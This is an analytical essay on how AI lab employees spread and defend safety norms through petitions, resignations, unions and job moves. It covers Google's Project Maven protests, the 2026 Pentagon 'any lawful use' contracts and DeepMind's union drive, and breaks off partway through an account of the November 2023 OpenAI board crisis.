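# Employee activism and researcher mobility as carriers of AI safety norms

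## How employees can carry a safety norm

AI safety norms are shared expectations about how people should build, test, release and use AI. People who hold these norms feel bound by them whether or not the law requires it. Employees of AI companies spread and defend them by signing petitions, objecting in meetings, resigning, taking their working habits to a new employer, or training newer colleagues. This activism is recent. In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, a US military programme that applied AI to drone footage, and in 2026 staff of leading labs resigned or signed public statements about the pace of AI development. A lab here is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

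Employees matter partly because much of AI safety began as voluntary practice at the labs. No law required Anthropic to publish its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy was an early frontier safety framework, a written statement of which dangerous abilities a lab tests its models for and what safeguards it will then apply. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a year. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such frameworks, but the law lets them write and revise the contents themselves. The employees who run the tests can tell whether a test was thorough or a manager cut it short to meet a launch date, which an outsider cannot easily learn from reading the framework.

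A norm differs from a safety practice, which is what a lab does, and either can exist without the other. A team that thinks a test is pointless may still run it because a regulator wants the result, and will probably stop if the rule is dropped. Or a team may firmly believe that nobody should release an untested model, and still release one in the week after a rival's launch.

What a norm restricts also matters. Some norms limit how customers use AI, for instance in weapons or surveillance. Any employee can understand a demand of this kind, and the company can meet it by turning down a contract, though a competitor may then take the work. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) notes the place of such activism in the international debate over banning lethal autonomous weapons. Other norms limit how a lab builds and releases its models. These burden the lab's main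 product, and often only a few specialists know enough to say that something has gone wrong. A company could easily be strict about one kind of norm and lax about the other, so we can infer little about its release decisions from a victory over a military contract.

### Where the leverage comes from

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) made an early economic case that AI workers have bargaining power. Almost everyone in the AI community is an employee rather than an owner, and their employers depend on highly skilled workers. A breakdown in talks with staff is expensive for these employers, so the staff can ask for more. Belfield also pointed to a coherent culture among AI workers, without which people with scarce skills would bargain only for themselves.

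Recruiters describe a very small market for AI talent. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on AI pay, a headhunter estimates that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a model. Matt Ward, head of recruiting at the coding-tool company Cursor, assumes that only 50 people in the world can do a given job well, according to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026). Recruiters have some interest in making talent sound rare, but pay offers also suggest that it is scarce. In 2025, the press reported that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, though Meta's spokesman disputed the figure because it combined different kinds of pay.

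In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) treats very high salary offers to AI researchers as a kind of insurance. A buyer considers what it would lose if a rival hired the person instead. Training a leading model can cost more than $100 million, so a researcher who prevents one failed run may save enough to cover several years of salary. On this account, companies pay the premium for whichever job is currently the bottleneck, and they stop paying it for that job when the bottleneck shifts, even if the same person is still doing the work.

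The scarcest employees are mostly the ones who make models more capable, so safety staff have less leverage on their own. A lab that loses its best pretraining researcher is in trouble at once, whereas a lab that loses the person who tests models for dangerous knowledge of biology may simply ship sooner for a while. Safety staff therefore have the most leverage when capability researchers or potential recruits agree with them. There is some reason to think recruits care, since IT之家 reports that candidates with several enormous offers may choose by whether they believe in a company's mission and team. If so, a reputation for taking safety seriously helps a lab recruit, and staff can damage that reputation by resigning publicly.

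Belfield credited the early successes partly to timing, since activists had reached policy debates while these were still new and technical. He expected the novelty to wear off but thought bargaining power would largely persist.

### Four routes

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for discontent inside organisations in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice means trying to change an organisation by speaking up, whether through a petition, an internal objection or a public letter. Exit means leaving it. Voice gives managers more information, because employees can name the contract or the missing test in a petition, while managers learn from a resignation only that somebody was unhappy. (A researcher who resigns and publishes the reasons is doing both.) But voice is harder, because it takes time, exposes employees to reprisals, and allows free riding, since colleagues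 who never sign the petition benefit just as much from the improved policy.

Later scholars distinguished vertical voice, which members address to those in charge, from horizontal voice, in which equals grumble and compare notes. Petitions rarely appear without much grumbling first. Managers also react to the mood of a workforce before anyone organises, so some of the most effective voice leaves no public trace.

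Employees seldom have a formal vote, but Anthropic is a partial exception. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a class of stock for employees other than the co-founders that carries votes on certain limited matters and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees acting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board. Employees could use such a power to defend a safety norm or to remove one.

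Hirschman's most useful point for AI labs is that exit can either strengthen or weaken voice. A credible threat to leave makes managers listen, but actual departures can have the opposite effect, because the people who leave first are often those who would have complained most effectively. In his example, when the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people who would have pressed for reform. He suspected that some managers welcome this. As Washington Monthly quotes him, the powerful may want to offer a way out to "those whose voice might be uncomfortable". Loyalty slows these departures, since people attached to an organisation will stay and argue for longer. A safety researcher with three outside offers can leave about as easily as anyone in any labour market. Such offers strengthen colleagues who have already organised, but where nobody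 has organised yet, the researcher will most likely take one and the argument will stop.

Researchers who leave one lab often join another, which gives safety norms a third route. Economists use the term "learning by hiring" for recruiting from competitors to gain knowledge that exists mainly in people's heads. 华尔街见闻 describes how this works in model training, where researchers talk of a "recipe" made up of the model's size, the mix of data, the order of training steps, and the many tricks learned from failed runs. Much of the recipe never appears in a paper or patent, and it moves between labs when people do. Safety researchers carry similar knowledge, such as how to design a test that a model cannot pass by luck. But the new employer decides what to use, and it may hire someone for their training tricks while ignoring their views on when to delay a release.

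The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered a reason to think the views might arrive anyway. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), they distinguished three processes that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from the state or from others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure is imitation, which is strongest when nobody knows what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions. When organisations hire people who have the same training, read the same work and meet at the same conferences, they import the same idea of how a job should be done. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the paper helped start a line of research on how hiring and the movement of staff change whole industries.

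In AI, the normative process could operate through the safety community, the network of researchers, funders and organisations that formed around reducing severe risks from AI before most labs had large safety teams. If every lab recruits its safety staff from this community, every lab acquires people with similar standards. But hiring from other professions spreads their norms just as well. A lab that hires thousands of engineers from consumer software companies imports that industry's habits, including releasing early and fixing later.

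The remaining route is teaching newcomers. It depends on professional identity, a person's sense of what a competent and decent member of their occupation does, whoever the employer is. Surveys of AI workers give some idea of how widely they share such a sense. Self-selection helps organisations somewhat. Applicants look for employers who resemble them, and hiring managers favour applicants who seem to fit. Temple University's *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* describes this pattern in its account of attraction and selection theory. A lab founded by people worried about AI risk should therefore attract more of them for a time.

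How long employees can carry a safety norm depends on how fast the staff grows. Figures from the data firm People in AI show that Anthropic's research staff grew by a net 150% or so in a year, and that the median researcher's tenure was 0.8 years. A group of 100 that grows to 250 has at least 150 newcomers, or 60% of the total, even if nobody leaves. Each veteran then has one or two new colleagues to persuade every year, on top of a full-time job. In the same data, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, so its headcount barely changed even though many people came and went.

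### What shares do to voice and exit

Labs pay staff partly in shares, and the rules for these shares affect all four routes. Employees come to own promised shares by working for a set time, which is called vesting. Suppose a lab promises an engineer 4,800 shares over four years, with 100 vesting for each month worked but none until she has stayed a year. She resigns after 18 months, when a share is worth $50, so she keeps 1,800 shares worth $90,000 and forfeits 3,000 worth $150,000. If the lab is a private company, she cannot sell her shares on a stock exchange and has to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell to investors. An offer that lets her sell a fifth of her shares would bring her $18,000 in cash before tax and leave her with shares worth $72,000. If the lab later holds an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, a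 lock-up will usually prevent her from selling the rest until certain dates.

The real sums are much larger. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) puts average share pay at OpenAI at about $1.5 million but warns that such figures run high. According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion after its IPO in November 2026. That is an average of nearly $44 million each, though that figure is a poor guide to what a recent hire holds.

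Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that directors, officers, current and former staff, and consultants, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Four more releases between 15 December and 2 February free about 1.3 billion shares, not all of them held by staff, and another 1.7 billion follow after the annual results. Later releases free the remaining holders to sell.

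Employees who quit lose their unvested shares, and by Hirschman's reasoning people who cannot easily leave should speak up more. But dismissed employees usually lose unvested shares too, which discourages speaking up whenever it might get someone fired. Vested shares that cannot yet be sold give former employees a stake in the company's share price, and so a reason to keep quiet after leaving. By contrast, someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign on principle, or to stay and keep raising objections.

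### Judging whether a norm took hold

A four-step scale lets readers compare cases as different as a petition against a weapons contract and a resignation over testing. At the first step, staff demanded the norm. At the second, the company adopted it in writing. At the third, the company followed it when doing so meant losing something, such as revenue, a customer or a lead over a rival. At the fourth, the company kept it after its advocates had left.

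One example is a rule that no model is released until a safety team has tested it. A staff letter asking for the rule reaches the first step, and a published policy reaches the second. If every model then passes on schedule, we learn little, because the rule has not yet blocked anything. The rule reaches the third step when tests run late or come back bad and the company delays the launch. The fourth step can be judged only later, by looking at what happened to the rule after the people who wrote it went to work elsewhere. Some cases are too recent to judge on that step, so they count as untested rather than failed.

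The scale records what happened to a norm but not whether staff caused it, which is much harder to establish. A company that drops a contract after a protest may already have had doubts about it, or may have feared bad press or the loss of other customers. Managers also have reasons to misreport their motives. They may credit staff to look responsive, or deny that staff had any influence to discourage the next petition. Good evidence would include internal documents from before the protest, a decision that reversed an announced plan, or a comparable lab where staff stayed quiet and the outcome was different.

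That last comparison rarely isolates a single cause. Labs watch each other, face the same governments and hire from the same pool, so all three of DiMaggio and Powell's processes would predict that several labs publish similar safety frameworks. Causation may also run the other way. If people who care about safety choose employers who already do, a lab's founders may be the reason for both its committed staff and its careful practices. The public record also overrepresents open conflict, because a manager who quietly drops a plan she knows her team would hate leaves no public evidence of their influence.

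## Google staff and military AI, from Project Maven to the 2026 Pentagon contract

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to help its analysts cope with video from about 1,100 drones. It wanted machine-learning software to pick out buildings and other objects in the footage, so that the Air Force could find targets faster in its campaign against the Islamic State. Google won a share of the work that September. According to The Intercept, the company tried to hide its part by working through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor.

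The Intercept and Gizmodo exposed the contract in March 2018. Google employees responded with a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google cancel the contract and swear off "warfare technology." More than 3,000 people had signed by mid-April, as Meyer reported in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (2018), and more than 4,000 by June.

Managers at first played the contract down, telling staff that it was worth only $9 million and that the work was "non-offensive". In April Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said at a staff meeting that the company was drafting ethical principles. She apologised for signing the Maven contract before it had any, and promised to take on no similar work until it did. But leaked emails showed that cloud executives expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year and hoped it would help them win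 bigger contracts. Bloomberg News reported in *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) that Google was a contender for two: a cloud computing deal called JEDI worth up to $10 billion and an $8 billion deal for email and office software.

The objectors wanted different limits on Google's military work. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, was content to sell services like Gmail to the military but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons. Others opposed any further work for the Pentagon. About a dozen people resigned. Outside Google, the academics Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani helped write a letter calling on the company to leave Maven and support a treaty against autonomous weapons. The letter had just over 90 signatures on the day of its release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and eventually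 had more than 1,000.

On 1 June Greene told the cloud division that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in March 2019. The organisers emailed everyone who had signed the petition. "We demonstrated that employees have a voice," they wrote, urging colleagues to watch how the company would enforce its principles.

Pichai published the principles on 7 June. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018), Castelino noted that activists were encouraged, but doubted that the principles were strong enough to keep Google out of another Maven. The wording gives some reason for doubt, because Google had described Maven as non-offensive, and a manager could have argued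 that the principles allowed it.

Google had conceded less than the organisers' email suggests. It worked on Maven for another nine months and never promised to stay out of military AI. The organisers understood Greene to have ruled out "similar" contracts, but nobody had settled what counted as similar. In 2019 The Intercept obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, explained that another company would take over Maven and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

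Still, Google dropped its bid for JEDI later in 2018, partly because the work might conflict with the principles. This puts the weapons pledge on the third step of the scale, where a company follows a norm at a loss. The loss was smaller than JEDI's $10 billion value suggests, because Google had been a long shot even before the protests. It had less experience than Microsoft or IBM with the older systems that large agencies use.

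A senior defence official told the trade publication Defense One that Google's internal ambivalence was "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. This is a reasonable concern for a military planner, since a supplier that may pull out whenever its engineers object is risky to depend on.

### The loss of the pledge

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says Google learned from the episode too. She told the reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that managers cracked down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and the company's internal social network. Staff had used these channels for much of their horizontal voice, or complaints to one another.

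Google also began firing protesters. In November 2019 it fired four employees, some of whom had organised against its work for US border authorities, and said they had broken data security rules. In April 2024 it fired 28 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and fired more the following week. Google said the protesters had disrupted its offices and kept colleagues from working. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees could see that protesting was now riskier than signing the Maven letter had been.

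By this time much of the opposition came from Google DeepMind, the London-based lab that builds the company's Gemini models. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised the founders that nobody would use the lab's AI for military purposes. In 2018 DeepMind and its co-founders, along with Jeff Dean, signed a public pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, 5% of the staff, wrote to management asking it to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

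On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. He has since told staff that the principles "haven't changed" and that Google judges each project by whether its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He argues that AI companies need to work with democratic governments so that democratic values prevail. He also thinks a trusted person who takes part in decisions protects these values better than a formal board, which "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

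Alex Turner, a research scientist who left over the 2026 contract, answers this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He writes that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, and that a promise to weigh benefits against harms commits nobody to anything. He adds that the person at the table faces the same pressure as a board would, with company shares and friendships at stake and less transparency. The change seems hard to deny, since the old text named two things Google would not do and the new text names neither.

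The pledge had therefore lasted a little under seven years. It failed at the fourth step, which is whether a company keeps a norm after its advocates have left. Employees did not respond to the revision with a mass petition like the one in 2018, but some at DeepMind responded by starting to organise a union.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, sent a memo ordering his officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Turner dates the memo to 9 January and says it gave contractors 180 days to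 accept.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded agreement by the 27th. Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic's Claude models posed a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's reasons, mostly from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He objected that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Michael took this as a sign that the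 company might disable its software. Anthropic replied that the episode was a misunderstanding and that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Even so, it is understandable that the military would worry about a supplier raising doubts during an operation.

The main objection to "any lawful use" is that the law permits much of what the staff feared. Government agencies may buy commercial data about Americans from brokers without a warrant, and legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that feeding such data to an AI system amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Legislators wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could easily combine millions of records into profiles of individuals.

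Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. A federal judge in San Francisco set aside one designation in August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the statute does not require a bad motive, and that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

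On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicts that the court will agree to do so, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The refusal shows a lab keeping to a norm on military use despite serious consequences, although Anthropic still completed a very large public share offering in November. It is weaker evidence of staff power, because the two prohibitions were already company policy and the chief executive defended them himself, so employees did not need to pressure him.

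### Staff at rival labs

Employees at Anthropic's competitors tried to get the whole industry to adopt its position. In the last week of February, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking the leaders of both companies to refuse the same two uses. In March, researchers from both companies signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, writing as experts that its concerns were legitimate.

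Eighteen of the signatures came from Google DeepMind, and Turner says he was responsible for eight of them. Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, also signed, and was the only Google executive to break the company's public silence. Turner quotes a New York Times report of 18 March 2026, based on accounts from two people familiar with the talks and a former official. They said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protested, and the staff signatures on the brief added to the worry that it might back out again.

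OpenAI had announced its own agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two red lines and claimed its contract protected them, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the language. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

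Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He added that OpenAI had published only part of the contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. If the guarantee holds, the protesters won something, but it is difficult to say which group was responsible. Staff, customers and the press all complained within days of one another, and OpenAI has good reason to worry about a boycott because it sells subscriptions to the public.

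### Google signs

Turner spent these weeks trying to prevent a similar deal at Google. His account is the fullest from inside any lab, but it is one man's, and he is angry with most of the people in it. He started from the view that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, because an AI lab's work depends on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought perhaps ten of them could persuade Pichai, or perhaps only Dean could. He also thought a larger coalition would be easier to break, since Pichai could offer its most senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and the rest would lose their nerve when a few accepted.

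So Turner organised support for Dean. About 250 DeepMind and research staff signed a petition to Dean within a day or two, and several senior employees indicated that they would back him if he confronted Pichai. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would rule out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. Under the proposal, a seven-member review body, including two members from the cloud business, would advise on contracts. Managers could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose when they had done so.

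Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the suggestion. Turner also messaged Hassabis directly, and Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff. They never gave him an assessment. Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

In late April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that this was the only way to be sure of avoiding harm, because nobody at Google would be able to see what the military did with the models. "We know that these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes," they wrote, in a letter quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The press reported both the letter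 and the signed contract on 27 April. The number of signatures rose to about 1,000 over the following week.

The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It adds that Google's technology "is not intended" for mass surveillance within the United States, or for weapons that select targets without proper human control, and that nobody "should" use it in these ways. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that these phrases create no enforceable obligation. Google cannot veto a use, and Bullock reads the contract as requiring the company to remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful government uses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said that on the available evidence the terms are "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

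Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Its spokeswoman Jenn Crider said that the company was part of a broad group of labs and cloud providers supporting national security, and that it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight. Google was one of several firms that the Pentagon named on 1 May as suppliers of AI for its classified networks. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) puts the number at seven, and later reports put it at eight. Google can also point out that its ethics review still stops some projects. Turner himself reports that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, and he counts this in its favour. But he objects that reviewers can stop a project only if they can see its purpose, and under an "any lawful purpose"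 contract the purposes stay classified.

A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Beatrice Nolan that current models like Gemini are too slow and too large to run inside a drone. The researcher worried more about precedent, since later models will be more capable and companies will find it harder to tighten terms they have already accepted.

Turner also connects the contract to a norm about how labs control their own models. One of the better ways to catch a model deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's staff cannot do this on an isolated military network, and Turner doubts that the Pentagon has people trained to do it. If he is right, a contract about how a customer may use the models also weakens this safety practice. He hopes the military will build that expertise with help from the government's own AI testers.

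### Resignations and a union

Turner quit without taking a job at another lab. In June René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned and said that management had lost its moral compass, as Collins reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). In August Dean announced that he was leaving to found a startup with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner welcomed this as consistent with Dean's 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public information connects Dean's departure to the contract.

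Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. She used up her sick leave and holiday, then resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who had quit that autumn because they feared AI might turn against humanity. She objected to what Google was already selling to the American and Israeli militaries. The BBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), spoke to several others who had recently left DeepMind or were about to leave.

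Liguori also made public a lifelong non-disparagement clause in DeepMind researchers' employment contracts. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind is now looking to amend these clauses, including in existing contracts. That would be a real gain for employees, but it would not change the military contracts.

Others organised, and on 5 May DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Stan (2026) reported that 98% had voted in favour, whereas Fortune (2026) reported that there had been no vote of DeepMind's employees as a whole. Both accounts can be true if only union members voted, but the 98% would then be weak evidence of what other staff think. Google declined to recognise the unions on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

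A union officer said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides of the question. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes in Britain, for a ballot that would bind the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, and Steinhorn at 1,200. As of 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon.

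The staff want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, and they intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Google says a union could bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. British law mostly supports Google, because it limits compulsory bargaining to those three subjects unless both parties agree to add more. So the staff could win the ballot and still have no legal power over a contract with the Pentagon. They would, however, have an organisation that managers can't close down the way they can a mailing list, and they could eventually call a lawful strike over pay or hours at a company that badly needs its researchers.

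### Why 2026 went differently

Laura Nolan puts much of the blame on layoffs. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and other technology companies made large cuts around the same time. An engineer who expects another round, and who would find fewer openings elsewhere, cannot credibly threaten to quit. Managers who hope that AI will soon replace engineers also have less reason to mind if she quits. The fall in the share of staff who signed petitions fits this account. In 2018, 4,000 employees signed, nearly 5% of a workforce of about 85,000. In 2026, 1,000 signed, about 0.5% of roughly 190,000. But staff had more than two months to gather signatures in 2018 and only about a week in 2026, so fear of layoffs can't account for the whole difference.

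Layoffs also don't explain what happened at DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has not had any in years and that its managers worry about losing people. Her sources are union supporters, who have an interest in saying so, but the high pay of AI researchers makes it believable. If job security mattered most, these employees should have won at least a few binding terms, but they won none. Job insecurity probably explains why no mass protest formed across Google, but it explains much less about why managers felt able to ignore the employees who would be hardest to replace.

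Organising was also difficult. Many employees never heard of the letter, or even of the deal, which Google did not announce internally. Yet Turner collected 250 signatures almost overnight, partly by privately messaging people who had reacted with a heart to his posts in a DeepMind discussion channel. Closing the forums seems to have cut DeepMind's activists off from the rest of Google more than from one another.

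The two protests came at different stages of a contract, which probably mattered more. In 2018 the press revealed an existing contract with an expiry date, and Google could satisfy much of the demand by letting it lapse. In 2026 Google negotiated in private and signed before most employees knew about the contract. Giving way would then have meant withdrawing from a new agreement with a government that had just punished another lab for refusing.

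Outside support was also weaker. More than 1,000 academics had backed the Maven protesters. In February 2026 Turner asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for campaigning against autonomous weapons, for a statement in support of Anthropic. At the closing session of a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris, attendees voted almost unanimously for such a statement by show of hands, and the organisers promised to poll members. According to Turner, they never held the poll and no statement followed.

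Google could also argue that its refusal would achieve nothing, since OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already signed. This was partly true in 2018 as well, when other technology companies wanted Maven and one of them took it over. Willing rivals make a refusal less useful to the cause, which weakens the case that staff can put to managers, but a company can still refuse, as Anthropic did in 2026 although its rivals were plainly willing to replace it. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He thinks an early show of independence by Google might have let it form a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, but no coalition formed.

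The growing penalty for refusing explains Google's decision better than the size of the contracts does. Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million, which would be a minor sum for Google, and Google had hoped to earn more than that each year from Maven. In 2018 Google lost a small contract and some goodwill at the Pentagon. In 2026 a company that refused could expect the government to label it a security risk and order military contractors to stop using its products in their Pentagon work. Google was especially exposed because it sells cloud services across the government and was fighting antitrust cases brought by the Justice Department. Turner says he listed these pressures in a memo in March, when his managers were still telling him that Google would not sign.

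Fear of punishment is therefore the best single explanation of why Google signed at all. It doesn't explain why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, since the Pentagon had apparently already agreed to OpenAI's. The more likely reason is that Google faced much less public anger. OpenAI had signed two months earlier, on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and took most of it. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan thought the company was hoping people had moved on.

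## The OpenAI staff petition to reinstate Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed a petition within about a day, compared with the roughly 5% of Google's staff who signed the Maven letter in 2018. No other AI lab's staff have acted together so effectively. By the following night they had most of what they asked for, bringing back Sam Altman as chief executive and forcing out most of the directors who had dismissed him. Those directors sat on a nonprofit board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits.

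### The board's powers and reasons

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI added a company that could raise money from investors and pay them a capped return, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Most directors were independent, and OpenAI (2023) noted in its announcement of Altman's dismissal that the independent directors held no equity. A majority of the board could remove the chief executive or a fellow director without warning.

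The board then had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The others were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier that year. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony in October 2025.

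On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman. They said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it hard for them to do their job. They gave no examples and mentioned no dispute about safety.

The details emerged later, many of them in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Sutskever had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Fortune (2026) reported.

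One of the directors' complaints concerned a safety practice. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had legal clearance to skip OpenAI's internal safety review. But the complaint was that he had misled colleagues, and nobody on the board argued that the model was dangerous. Sutskever admitted that he knew of the episode only secondhand and did not know whether the review took place. He had not spoken to the other people named in his memo. If the directors had wanted to persuade the staff, they would have had fairly little evidence about safety to show them.

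### From the dismissal to the petition

The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as its chairman. He quit that evening. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left the same day, including Jakub Pachocki, the research director, and Aleksander Mądry, who led the team assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models.

Investors, including Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, according to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023). Meanwhile, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalls that he was very unhappy about the idea but that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

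Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate, and Murati tried to bring him back. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI team.

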